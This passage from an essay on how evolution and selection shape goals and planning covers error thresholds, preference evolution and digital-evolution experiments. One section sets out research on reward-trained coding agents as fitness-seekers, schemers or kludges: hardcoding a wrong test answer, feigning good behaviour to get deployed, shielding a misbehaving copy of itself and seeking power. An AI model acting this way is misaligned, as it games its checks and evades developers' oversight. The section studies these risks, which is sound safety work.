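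A goal-directed agent also has to rank outcomes, and Sterelny denied that the argument from hostile environments extends to preferences. The parts of an organism all depend on its survival, so they would not benefit from misleading signals about thirst. Most animals may need only clear internal signals and a built-in ranking of drives. Sterelny thought that preferences based on representations of goals might exist only in humans, their extinct relatives and perhaps a few other species.

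Spurrett replies that there is a limit to how clear internal signals can be, and that what an animal gains from an action also depends on the outside world. Thirst may be an honest signal, but an animal can't tell from thirst alone whether the nearer water hole is worth the risk. An animal that already has belief-like states could therefore benefit from tracking the value of different outcomes. This argument seems right. The claim that an organism's parts all work toward the same end also has exceptions, since the lancet liver fluke changes an ant's behaviour from inside.

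Papineau doubts that drives and preferences are so different. A drive can be aimed at something outside the body, as the sex drive is, and animals can learn new wants. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on the way to food will come to value reaching the landmark. If Papineau and Spurrett are right, simple forms of ranking are probably much more common among animals than Sterelny believed.

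### The limit on length

An organism has to inherit its responses as well as acquire them, and copying errors limit how much it can inherit. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out this limit in 1971 for the simplest case, in which the best type leaves s times as many copies as each of the others. The best type is L units long (letters of RNA, for example), and each unit has a chance u of being miscopied.

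A copy of the best type is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. For every copy that a rival leaves, the best type therefore leaves s × e^(−uL) perfect ones. If this number is below 1, the best type loses ground in every generation, even though it produces the most offspring, because too many of them are no longer of its type. It lasts only if s × e^(−uL) > 1, and taking logarithms gives the error threshold:

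L < ln(s)/u

With s = 10 and u = 0.001, the limit is about 2,300 units. With s = 2 and u = 0.01, it is about 69. A tenfold increase in copying accuracy allows a type to be ten times as long, whereas a tenfold increase in s adds only 2.3/u to the limit. Errors keep the best type from taking over even at lengths well below the limit. With s = 10 and u = 0.001, a type 1,000 units long settles at about 30% of the population and one 2,000 units long at about 4%, with miscopied descendants making up the rest.

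The derivation leaves out errors that restore the original and treats every change as equally harmful. In a real genome many changes do no damage, so L should count only the sensitive units, where a change does harm. Types with fewer sensitive units are more robust, which gives them an advantage. Suppose one type has s = 10 and 2,000 sensitive units, while another has s = 3 and 500. With u = 0.001, the first leaves 1.35 intact copies for each copy of an ordinary rival, and the second leaves 1.82 and wins. Harris calls this the "survival of the flattest" and notes that experiments with evolving viruses have confirmed the prediction.

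The threshold also applies to the table of responses. If each of its 1,048,576 entries is used equally often, and a wrong response cuts offspring from 2 to 0.5, getting one entry right raises the logarithm of growth by only ln(4)/1,048,576, or about 1.3 millionths, per generation. Selection can preserve the entry only if the error rate is lower than that. DNA's rate of about one error per hundred million letters is low enough, but chance would outweigh so small an advantage in all but very large populations. At u = 0.001, rarely used entries would decay long before the organism needed them. A compact model that the organism uses every day is easier to preserve, because an error in it does harm almost at once.

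Texts that people copy can also fall below the threshold. If 11% of copies contain changes, as on Facebook, an exact wording can persist among equally matched rivals only if people copy it about 12% more often than the others. A retold story can survive far more errors because people reconstruct its plot, though not its wording.

For computer files, u is effectively zero, because a computer can check a copy against the original and repeat the copying if a single digit differs. The threshold therefore sets no limit on L. An AI model may have hundreds of billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, yet its thousandth copy can be identical to the first. Even a tiny advantage is enough to preserve a type of this size. The threshold can still limit a chatbot persona that spreads through posts and new conversations, because each new model or user may change the text.

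Exact copying also removes the accidental errors that supply selection with new variants. Changes to AI systems must come from other sources, such as people who retrain them or, in Harris's model of self-designing AI, the systems themselves. A lineage that controls its own rate of change could switch mutation off, leaving selection to act only on existing differences.

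## What selection on behaviour says about inner goals

The models of sensing and planning show when predicting outcomes is advantageous. A planner also has to rank those outcomes, and the models don't specify how. Selection depends on what a system does, because its actions affect how many copies it leaves, but two systems can do the same thing for different reasons.

Selection can favour a motive for its effect on behaviour only where rival motives lead to different behaviour. The Price equation makes this exact. Suppose that half of a population of foragers eat fruit because they like sweetness, and the other half want young and have worked out that eating fruit will help them raise more. As long as all sweet fruit is nourishing, both types forage alike and leave 2 offspring each. The covariance between motive and fitness is zero, so if both motives take the same resources to maintain,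 only drift can change their shares. Then a sweet but slightly poisonous berry spreads. The foragers that like sweetness eat it and leave 1.8 offspring each, while the others learn what it does, avoid it and still leave 2. Mean fitness is now 1.9 and the covariance is 0.05, so the share of foragers that want young rises from 50% to about 52.6% in one generation.

### Organisms as adaptation executers

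The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides described individual organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation is a mechanism that spread because it helped earlier carriers reproduce. An organism runs the mechanisms it has inherited, whether or not they help it reproduce now.

Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman who salts her eggs. A biologist who thinks of people as fitness-maximisers might ask how the salt increases her number of descendants. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism produces the taste for salt, and how that mechanism matched the body's needs and the salt supply of Pleistocene hunter-gatherers. If salt was scarce then, a strong liking for it would have been useful, and the liking remains even though salt is now cheap.

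Some human mechanisms do seek goals, but immediate ones, such as keeping warm or protecting a child. Tooby and Cosmides were sure that no human mechanism represents maximum fitness as its goal, and thought that probably no computational system could. The second claim seems too strong, since a person can decide to have as many descendants as possible, but such a goal is hard to plan for. Someone who lights a fire feels warmer within minutes, whereas the effect on their number of grandchildren takes decades to appear and is mixed up with the effects of everything else they did. A planner that ranks outcomes by warmth therefore has far less to predict than one that ranks them by number of descendants.

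In familiar circumstances, an organism can be both an "executer" and a "maximiser", because the first term describes how it works and the second describes why it works that way. Similarly, a chess program only executes instructions, yet we rightly describe it as looking for the move with the highest value. But the program still searches for the best-scoring move when it reaches a position that has never occurred before, whereas people who gained access to reliable contraception did not search for the behaviour that would leave the most descendants. Many of them planned carefully to have sex without having children. Fitness is therefore an as-if goal for people, while food, sex and the safety of their children are goals that they represent.

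### Unity of purpose

An organism must have what Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls unity of purpose before we can attribute even an as-if goal to it. This means that its traits evolved because they all contribute to a single overall goal, usually the organism's own fitness. A single trait can have a function, but we attribute wanting and trying to the whole animal. So when we say that a meerkat wants to warn its companions, we assume that its other traits do not work against its warning them. We make the same assumption about people. If someone's aims conflict badly enough, we can no longer say what that person is trying to achieve.

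An organism's traits sometimes don't all serve the same goal. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have a variant X chromosome with genes that destroy all the sperm carrying a Y. These males produce far fewer viable sperm than others, but every sperm that survives carries the variant. A normal male passes his X chromosome to half his offspring, so the variant gains whenever its carrier has more than half the normal number. Most of the male's traits, such as his mating behaviour, increase his number of offspring, but this one reduces it. An ant infected with the lancet liver fluke also behaves in conflicting ways, since it forages, which helps it survive, but also climbs grass, which makes it more likely to be eaten.

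Such conflict is usually limited. Most genes in a body can reach the next generation only if the body reproduces, and organisms have evolved ways to keep the exceptions in check, such as the fair division of chromosomes between sperm or eggs. A review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that this is why organisms are his main examples of biological agents, ahead of genes and groups.

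Unity of purpose justifies only describing an organism as if it had a goal. A worker honeybee eats eggs laid by other workers as if it wanted the queen's offspring raised instead, but in Okasha's view it wants nothing and is following its hormones. Conversely, a person's desires may conflict although every one of them evolved because it helped people reproduce. Some biologists suspect that conflict between genes from the mother and the father causes some of the conflict people feel, but Okasha treats this as speculative and doesn't rely on it.

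### When selection favours selfish preferences

The genes in a body work together because they mostly share a fate. Individuals who tend to meet others of their own type also share a fate, though to a lesser extent, and this affects which preferences selection favours. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) models this effect in individuals who interact in pairs and cannot see each other's preferences. They inherit their preferences, choose the actions that best satisfy them, and receive payoffs that determine how fast their type spreads.

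Let π(x, y) be the payoff to someone who does x while the partner does y. Alger and Weibull consider individuals who try to maximise

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

The first term is the individual's own payoff. The second is the payoff x would bring if the partner also did x. Considering that payoff resembles following Kant's rule of acting only as you could want everyone to act. The weight κ, which Alger and Weibull call the degree of morality, runs from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for someone who considers only the second term.

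How people meet determines which κ selection favours. Let σ be the chance that a member of a very rare new type meets another member of that type. It is 0 if everyone meets at random, and 1/2 if siblings interact and inherit the trait from one parent. Suppose everyone does y, and a few newcomers do x. A newcomer gets π(x, x) with probability σ and π(x, y) otherwise, so its average payoff is

(1 − σ) π(x, y) + σ π(x, x)

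This is the formula for u with κ equal to σ. Residents with that degree of morality therefore already choose whatever would work best for a newcomer. If there is only one best choice, any newcomer that acts differently will do worse and die out.

A prisoner's dilemma from the same paper shows the result in numbers. Each player can cooperate or defect, and the payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

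| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 2 |
| Defect | 7 | 3 |

When people meet at random, σ is 0 and selection favours pure self-interest. Defecting gives a player more whatever the partner does, so everyone defects and gets 3, although mutual cooperation would give everyone 5.

Now let σ be positive. Among defectors, a rare type that cooperates with probability x averages 3 + (4σ − 1)x − σx². When x is small, this is more than 3 only if σ is above 1/4. As σ increases from 1/4 to 2/3, the favoured type's probability of cooperating, (4σ − 1)/(1 + σ), rises from 0 to 1. Siblings, for whom σ is 1/2, would cooperate two-thirds of the time and average about 4.56. A newcomer that always defected would average 4.33 among them, and one that always cooperated would average 4.5.

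Even in this model, selection does not always determine the motive. When σ is 0.2, the theorem gives a degree of morality of 0.2, but people with that degree defect every time, as purely selfish people do, and both types get a payoff of 3. Alger and Weibull also show that every degree of morality does equally well when a person's payoff does not depend on what the partner does. Under their conditions, the same behaviour evolves whether individuals reason from preferences or are born with fixed strategies. The model assumes that planners exist, so it cannot explain why they do.

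Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, compared these moral types with ordinary altruists, who add σ times the partner's payoff to their own. They found a loophole in the definition of stability. A type counts as stable if it does better than a rare newcomer in every equilibrium, meaning every combination of choices that neither type would want to change. Some games have no equilibrium, so the moral type counts as stable there without any comparison of payoffs. Akdeniz and colleagues closed the loophole by letting players randomise, in one of two ways. Under the first, the altruists earned more wherever the two types behaved differently. Under the second, every equilibrium among moral types was also an equilibrium among altruists. In the prisoner's dilemma above, for example, altruists who count half of the partner's payoff can also settle on cooperating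 two-thirds of the time, so watching the players would not reveal whether they cared about their partners or about a rule.

The advantage of self-interest under random meeting also depends on preferences being private. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives the example of two people fishing in the same lake, where each person's effort leaves less for the other. If one puts in effort x and the other y, the first gets (10 − y/2)x − x². Two people who each maximise their own payoff both choose an effort of 4 and get 16. Suppose one is replaced by a spiteful newcomer, who maximises their own payoff minus half of the other person's. The newcomer fishes harder, at about 4.52, and the other person, who can see the spite and expects this, cuts back to about 3.87. The newcomer gets 16.02 and the other person 14.98. Because 16.02 is more than the 16 that self-interested people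 get with each other, spite spreads while it is rare, even though the people it displaces were trying to maximise the payoff that selection acts on. When one person's effort makes the other's more productive, as in teamwork, a little visible altruism has the same advantage.

*Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018), a survey of this research, concludes that evolution favours material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. This conclusion is about motives, so it does not contradict Hendrycks's claim that competition will make AI systems selfish, which is about the effects of their behaviour.

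### Three motives for one coding agent

AI training also selects on behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is breeder selection because people set the criteria, but those criteria usually apply to what the system does.

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the "behavioral selection model" to predict which motives such training would produce. It treats training as competition among cognitive patterns, the parts of a system's computation that influence its actions. A pattern is fit if the actions it causes during training lead to its having influence after deployment, when the developer puts the system to work. The model places these steps in a causal graph, which for a coding agent looks roughly like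 this:

code the agent writes → tests pass → high reward → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern influences the deployed agent → later effects on the world

Suppose the agent has to repair a program that calculates sales tax, and one of the tests expects a wrong answer. A correct repair fails that test, but the agent can get full marks by adding a line that returns the wrong answer for that input. At least three kinds of motive would lead it to add the line.

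A fitness-seeker wants influence after deployment for its own sake, or something shortly before that influence in the graph, such as reward. It adds the line because the grader will give it a high score. A schemer wants something later in the graph, perhaps control of a lot of computing power in ten years. It adds the line because a low score might lead training to weaken the pattern that pursues this goal. A kludge is a patchwork of narrower drives that mostly concern earlier steps. It adds the line because one of its drives is to make tests pass. Another drive might be to tell users that their ideas are good.

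All three write the same code and get the same reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the best versions of each as about equally fit, so selection on behaviour alone cannot say which will emerge. They can act very differently in unfamiliar situations:

| | In a sealed test, developers truthfully offer the agent control of its own training | The agent has to check the work of a copy of itself that is misbehaving |
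|---|---|---|
| Seeker of reward on the current task | Sets its reward to the maximum | Reports the copy if it expects a reward for doing so |
| Schemer | Behaves well so that developers will deploy it | May stay silent if the copy shares its long-term goal |
| Kludge | Depends on which drives the offer triggers | Depends on which drives the task triggers |

These are predictions about idealised types, and Redwood Research expects real systems to have less clear-cut motives. The sealed test works only if the agent believes the offer. A reward-seeker has a reason to behave well if it suspects that developers will interrupt it and train against what it did. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the developers didn't intend. By itself, it is weak evidence of a system's type, because any of the three types might do it.

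Fitness-seekers with different goals can also behave identically. One might want reward for the whole task, while another might want only the "return" on its current action, which is the reward that follows that action, usually with later rewards counting for less. When the only reward comes at the end of the task, as is common for language models, the two act identically. A third might care about reward only as a means of remaining influential. These differences could matter a great deal, because an agent that cares only about its current action has little opportunity to seize power, while one that cares about lasting influence may be willing to wait.

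The sealed test separates the motives only if nobody selects on its result. Developers might respond to a failure by training the system until it passes. Redwood Research warns that this could remove the easily noticed reward-seekers and leave influence-seekers or schemers, which would pass to keep their influence. The training might also teach a reward-seeker never to believe such an offer.

### What could break the tie

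If the three motives are equally fit, something other than reward must determine which one prevails, and the simplest candidate is how common each was when training began. Suppose each motive's share of attempts grows in proportion to the reward it earns, and that kludges begin with 90% of the attempts, fitness-seekers with 9% and schemers with 1%. As long as all three earn the same reward, those shares never change. Developers usually start reinforcement learning with a model that has already learned to predict a huge amount of human text, so the motives people describe in writing may be more common at the start.

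How common a motive is at the start also matters when reinforcement favours it only slightly over others. If reinforcement raises a motive's odds by 5% in each round of training, a motive that initially drives one attempt in 100 needs about 95 rounds to drive half of all attempts. One that initially drives one in 10,000 needs about 190, and training may end before then.

Simplicity could favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because each has a single goal that applies to every task. Coding, translation and every other training task could strengthen a desire for reward, provided that what the system learns about seeking reward in one task carries over to the others, whereas only tasks with tests strengthen a drive to make tests pass. This advantage would grow with the variety of tasks.

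If training penalises long reasoning, however, habits have an advantage. An agent that habitually makes tests pass can start at once, whereas one that wants reward may first have to work out what the grader will reward. A schemer has even more to work out, since it has to connect good behaviour now with a distant goal. Redwood Research suggests that this extra reasoning may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker, because during training it always leads to the same answer: seek reward or influence. But a capable system might do such reasoning rarely and remember the conclusion, in which case skipping it would save little time.

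Developers can also change which motives selection favours. In inoculation prompting, they tell the system during training that it may exploit flaws in the task. An agent that wants to do as its developers ask can then add the line to the tax program without disobeying them, so it does not lose reward to less scrupulous agents. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

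Evolution gave people a patchwork of drives and no general desire for gene copies, which is some evidence for the kludge. But when those drives evolved, no animal had a concept of a gene, so selection could not favour a variant that wanted more copies of its genes. A language model has read about reward and training before reinforcement learning begins, so it could at least come to want reward, which weakens the comparison. Still, a system that understands reward need not want it, just as people who learn about genes seldom start trying to maximise their copies.

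The model's proponents have since said that it leaves out the effect of reflection, which might be the main source of AI motives. They also note that culture explains much of what people want, and they expect something similar in AI systems that can remember, keep learning and communicate with one another. Motives could then change after deployment, when the selection that produced them has ended.

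### What broad competence requires

If a system can do enough different things, its behaviour is better evidence of what it knows than of what it wants. A narrow skill is weak evidence, because a simple rule may produce it. The jumping spider *Portia* takes detours to reach its prey, even when it loses sight of the prey on the way, and it seems to study the route before setting off. According to Okasha, experiments show that it steers by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its view, without planning. A rule that simple could not produce the behaviour of a system that can reach a wide range of goals.

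*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim. The agent acts in a world with a finite number of states. It can see which state it is in, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. It is given a goal, which can be a sequence of steps, such as "reach the workshop, then pick up the tool, then find the engineer", or a choice between two sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The proof assumes that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

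Anyone who can give a competent agent goals and watch its choices can work out the probabilities that govern its world. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. An experimenter tells the agent to pull the lever 100 times. Before it starts, the agent must choose whether it will succeed by opening the door at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. If its choice switches when k is about 30, the lever must work about 30% of the time. The experimenter learns this without looking inside the agent or trying the lever.

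If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a probability of 0.5, an agent that performs optimally on goals of depth 51 gives an estimate within 0.1 of the truth. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success gives the same accuracy at depth 501. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so even a very capable agent need not know how often such rare events occur.

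Richens and colleagues also proved that the result does not hold for agents that optimise only for the next step. The same choices could be optimal whatever the probability of any one transition, so the choices can't be used to infer it. A system that responds perfectly to immediate goals, like the simpler systems on the ladder from fixed behaviour to planning, need not contain a model of its world.

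They tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory suggests. The error fell this way even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world or choose partly at random, and to agents with less general abilities.

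If selection rewards success at many long and varied tasks, then whatever succeeds must carry the information that a planner would need. This applies directly to AI systems that follow instructions, but less clearly to animals, because nobody gives an animal arbitrary goals, and an animal can leave many descendants while being good at only a few things. Richens and colleagues suggest that the theorem could explain how advanced cognition evolved without appealing to social life or an uncertain food supply. That explanation requires that ancestral animals faced a wide variety of multi-step goals with little room for failure, which the theorem does not show.

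The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain a model of the world, but it doesn't show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the agent may not use this model for planning. An enormous table with the right response to every goal in every situation would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. Such a table is unlikely because it would be so hard to store and learn, but the theorem doesn't take that difficulty into account.

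The theorem does not cover the agent's own desires, because the experimenter supplies the goal. Planning works out what to do from a model of the world and a goal, whereas Richens and colleagues work out the model from the goal and the agent's behaviour. To find the goal, one would have to start from the agent's behaviour and a model of the world, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Even if the agent always behaves optimally, one cannot fully determine its goal this way without observing it in several different environments.

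For example, the three coding agents (the fitness-seeker, the schemer and the kludge) could all become good enough at long programming tasks for the theorem to apply. An experimenter could then recover much the same model of the software from each. Each agent would follow its instructions, but the recovered model would contain no information about why it did so.

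## Evolution experiments with molecules and simple programs

The theorem about world models describes agents that already succeed at many goals but does not show that selection would produce them. Experiments address that question more directly. Short molecules and small programs reproduce quickly, so researchers can start from a known ancestor, control what makes some descendants multiply faster than others, and check which working parts the descendants lost or gained.

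### Viral RNA in a test tube

Inside a bacterium, the RNA of the phage Qβ needs genes for its shell, for bursting the cell and for part of its copying enzyme. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, made these genes unnecessary by putting the RNA in a tube with the finished enzyme and the building blocks of RNA. A molecule's success then depended only on how fast it multiplied.

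After 20 minutes the experimenters moved 8% of the mixture to a fresh tube of enzyme and building blocks. They made 74 such transfers and shortened the reactions in stages from 20 minutes to 5. The shorter reactions increased the advantage of molecules that the enzyme could copy quickly.

After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the ninth, molecules of the original length had disappeared, and by the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. The enzyme then made new molecules 15 times as fast as it had with the original RNA. Shorter length accounts for a factor of about six, since one full-length strand has enough letters for six short ones. The enzyme also joined letters together 2.6 times as fast, which suggested to Mills and colleagues that the shortened RNA worked better with it.

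The RNA could lose only some of its sequence, because random fragments of Qβ's RNA cannot complete a round of copying. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost its genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognises. The same review describes a version with a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had three point mutations and was more resistant to the chemical. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969) instead kept one building block so scarce that an earlier variant grew at a quarter of its normal rate. Ten transfers produced a different variant.

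How the RNA evolved therefore depended on what limited its copying. But the experimenters supplied the enzyme every time, so none of these molecules copied itself.

### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. The ecologist Thomas Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. Random errors changed instructions in memory and in new copies. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, starting with those that were oldest or had made the most errors. Later work on such digital organisms includes *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026).

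Programs in Tierra locate code by matching patterns of 0s and 1s. A short pattern follows each jump instruction, and the computer searches outward through memory for its complement, in which the 0s and 1s are swapped. The ancestor program Ray wrote had one pattern at its beginning, another (1110) at its end, and a third (1100) at the start of its copying code. To reproduce, it found its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, reserved that much memory and called the copying code.

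In Tierra, a single mutation was enough to produce a parasite. If the third digit of the copying code's label changes from 0 to 1, the label becomes 1110, the same as the end label. The program then measures its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring has no copying code. The offspring still calls that code, and the search for it continues into neighbouring memory. Tierra prevents programs from overwriting one another but lets them run one another's instructions. If a complete program lies within range, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the offspring's processor runs the copying code it finds there. The processor still holds the offspring's location and length, so the neighbour's code copies the parasite.

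The parasite does not harm its host directly, but it competes with the host and has little more than half as much code to copy. When parasites become common, many have no host within range. Their failed calls count as errors, so the reaper deletes these parasites and the hosts recover. The two populations therefore rise and fall in cycles.

Other programs evolved in response. Some with 79 instructions were resistant, and the 45-instruction parasite soon died out among them. One of its descendants, in which seven instructions replaced one, could live alongside these resistant hosts. "Hyper-parasites" evolved next. When a parasite calls a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction routine instead of returning control to the parasite. This routine measures the hyper-parasite again and stores the result in the parasite's processor, which from then on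 makes copies of the hyper-parasite. With a captured processor as well as its own, a hyper-parasite can produce two offspring at once, as Ray later illustrated in *hyper-parasites* (1996).

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Then 61-instruction programs took over. They could reproduce only next to others like themselves, because each needed its neighbour's end label to get back to its own beginning. Eventually, 27-instruction cheaters settled between these neighbours and captured the processors passing between them.

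The hyper-parasite's trap consists of a jump and a measurement, although these behaviours all look like strategy. It contains no representation of a parasite and would run the same way if parasites had never existed. It is much closer to fixed behaviour than to planning.

### Replicators from random code

Ray started with a working replicator, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programs' language, BFF, has only ten instructions, so most of the 256 possible byte values do nothing. In every round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and separated the halves again. Instructions could copy or alter bytes anywhere in the pair, so a program could overwrite its partner or itself. The researchers never scored or selected programs, but a program that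 overwrote its partners with copies of itself would become more common.

To detect this, they measured how repetitive the whole population was. For a text of n bytes, their measure is

high-order entropy = H − K/n

Here H is the average uncertainty about a single byte, given how often each value occurs, and K is the size of the text after compression, both in bits. Random bytes do not compress, so H and K are about equal and the result is near zero. A population made of copies of one program compresses to almost nothing, so the result is close to H. The researchers also labelled each byte with the place it first appeared. When a replicator took over, the number of different labels fell sharply, and in one run they traced the first replicator to a particular program in epoch 2,355.

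In experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. Few of these replicators can have been present from the start. When the researchers planted a handwritten replicator, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs, but without one, only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover in that time. Turning off random mutation made little difference. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

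Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up from the same Google team, corrected part of this conclusion. The earlier measure could detect a replicator only after it had spread. The new test examines one program at a time. It runs the program next to random bytes, takes whatever ends up in the partner's place, runs that next to new random bytes, and so on for five generations. If several such chains end with mostly the same bytes as the original, the program is a replicator. With this test, the team compared interacting programs with programs that a computer simply generated at random:

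| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in BFF | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it is the length of a program, so it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. Interaction produced replicators faster than uniform guessing, but well-chosen guessing was faster still. Interaction was necessary only for a replicator to spread.

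Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over in almost all runs within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write had 60 bytes. None arose in billions of executions, even in a variant of SUBLEQ that allows a 25-byte replicator. When the researchers planted a replicator, it spread quickly in both SUBLEQ and the variant. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues have no general theory of this, but a first replicator seems to arise by chance only where a very short one is possible.

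### A logic function in Avida

In the experiments described so far, no program gained anything by doing a task. Avida, another system of self-copying programs, can give extra processing energy to programs that perform logical operations on numbers. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how a complex ability evolves. The ancestral program had 50 instructions, 15 needed for copying and 35 that did nothing.

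The hardest of the nine rewarded functions was EQU, which compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The only logical instruction available was "nand", and a program had to use it at least five times to perform EQU, along with instructions that move numbers around. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions. Performing a function for the first time in its lifetime multiplied a program's energy supply, by 2 for the easiest functions and by 32 for EQU. These factors multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions would get energy about 34 million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

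EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations over about 16,000 generations. It never evolved in another 50 populations where only EQU earned a reward, even though these produced more genetic variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, the ancestor's length, so mutation is very unlikely to assemble a complicated function all at once. Rewards for simpler functions keep useful parts in the population until a mutation combines them.

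Lenski and colleagues followed one lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change, in a program of 60 instructions. Disabling any one of 35 instructions destroyed EQU, and 22 of those were also needed for simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU appeared had disabled one of the simplest functions and reduced fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had that genotype. Yet when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. Selection could not have preserved the harmful mutation for its future value, so the lineage was lucky that the next mutation came immediately.

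In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU would have been harmful without the reward for EQU, often because it destroyed another function. But the reward was 32-fold, and in the model of sensing, an ability that multiplies offspring by 32 is worth having unless it also reduces them by about 97%. The ability itself is not planning, because the program computes the same function whatever numbers it receives and does not compare this with alternatives.

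### Controllers that remember

*The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) uses a task that requires memory. A block two or four squares wide falls diagonally through a grid, and an agent on the bottom row moves sideways to catch the small blocks and avoid the large ones. The agent's four sensors point straight up, with a gap two squares wide in the middle. Five of the eight possible sensor patterns can occur with either size of block, so the agent has to combine readings from at least two moments to tell the block's size and where it will land.

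The agents' controllers had ten internal units between the sensors and the motors. Half the runs used artificial neural networks, and half used "Markov brains", which are networks of logic gates. Each population had 100 controllers and evolved for 10,000 generations. Each controller faced all 80 combinations of starting position, block size and direction, and each additional success raised its expected number of copies by 21%.

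Of 200 runs with Markov brains, 18 produced a controller that made no mistakes. None of the 200 neural-network runs did, although the best got 77 of the 80 cases right and average performance was still improving. Mutations affect the two designs differently, so the gap does not show that neural networks are worse at such tasks in general.

Marstaller and colleagues measured how much information a controller's internal and motor units carried about the world beyond what its sensors showed at that moment. A camera would score zero because its contents come entirely from its current input. The measure rose as performance improved. Fitter Markov brains tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.55), but there was no such correlation among the neural networks. The Markov brains' movements also came to depend less on the latest sensor reading and more on their internal states.

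Selection in this experiment depended only on catches and misses, and memory evolved because the task required it. Having memory does not make the controllers planners, because a controller with a fixed reaction to each remembered pattern could score just as highly.

### Rewards that serve fitness

The falling-block controllers did not learn during their lives. For an agent that does, selection can also act on what it finds rewarding. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separated this reward from fitness. Their agents adjust their behaviour to get more reward, while an outer search compares reward functions by how well the agents do in terms of fitness. The best reward function is

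r* = argmax E[F(h)]

where h is the life history of an agent that learns with reward function r, F is the fitness that this history earns, and E averages over the environments the agent might face.

Agents can achieve higher fitness when they are rewarded for more than fitness itself. Suppose fitness is the number of meals an agent eats, and the only food is ten rooms away at the end of a corridor. An agent that finds only meals rewarding has no reason to prefer one direction until it has eaten. If it wanders at random, it needs 100 steps on average to reach the food. A curious agent, which also finds unvisited rooms rewarding, can walk there in ten. If agents starve after 50 steps, usually only the curious one will eat. Curiosity would not help an agent that already knew where the food was.

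In two computational experiments, Singh and colleagues found that the best reward functions could make agents value some behaviour for its own sake, as well as outcomes more closely tied to fitness. In their view, the two kinds of reward differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success.

Animals seem to have such rewards. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploration leads to food. These are examples of what Tooby and Cosmides meant by executing adaptations. Some of the agents in the experiments also learn a model of their environment, so they are closer to planners than any program in Tierra or Avida is. But the researchers wrote the learning algorithm, so the search selected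 the agents' rewards and did not have to produce their ability to pursue them.

### What makes extra machinery pay

The experiments suggest a simple rule. Where only copying counts, replicators lose machinery, and where the environment also pays for a task, they can gain the machinery to do it. But in Spiegelman's tubes, every unnecessary part also slowed copying. Tierra and Avida can remove that handicap by giving longer programs more processing time:

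| Conditions | What happened to program length |
|---|---|
| Tierra, processor time favours short programs | Small parasites multiplied |
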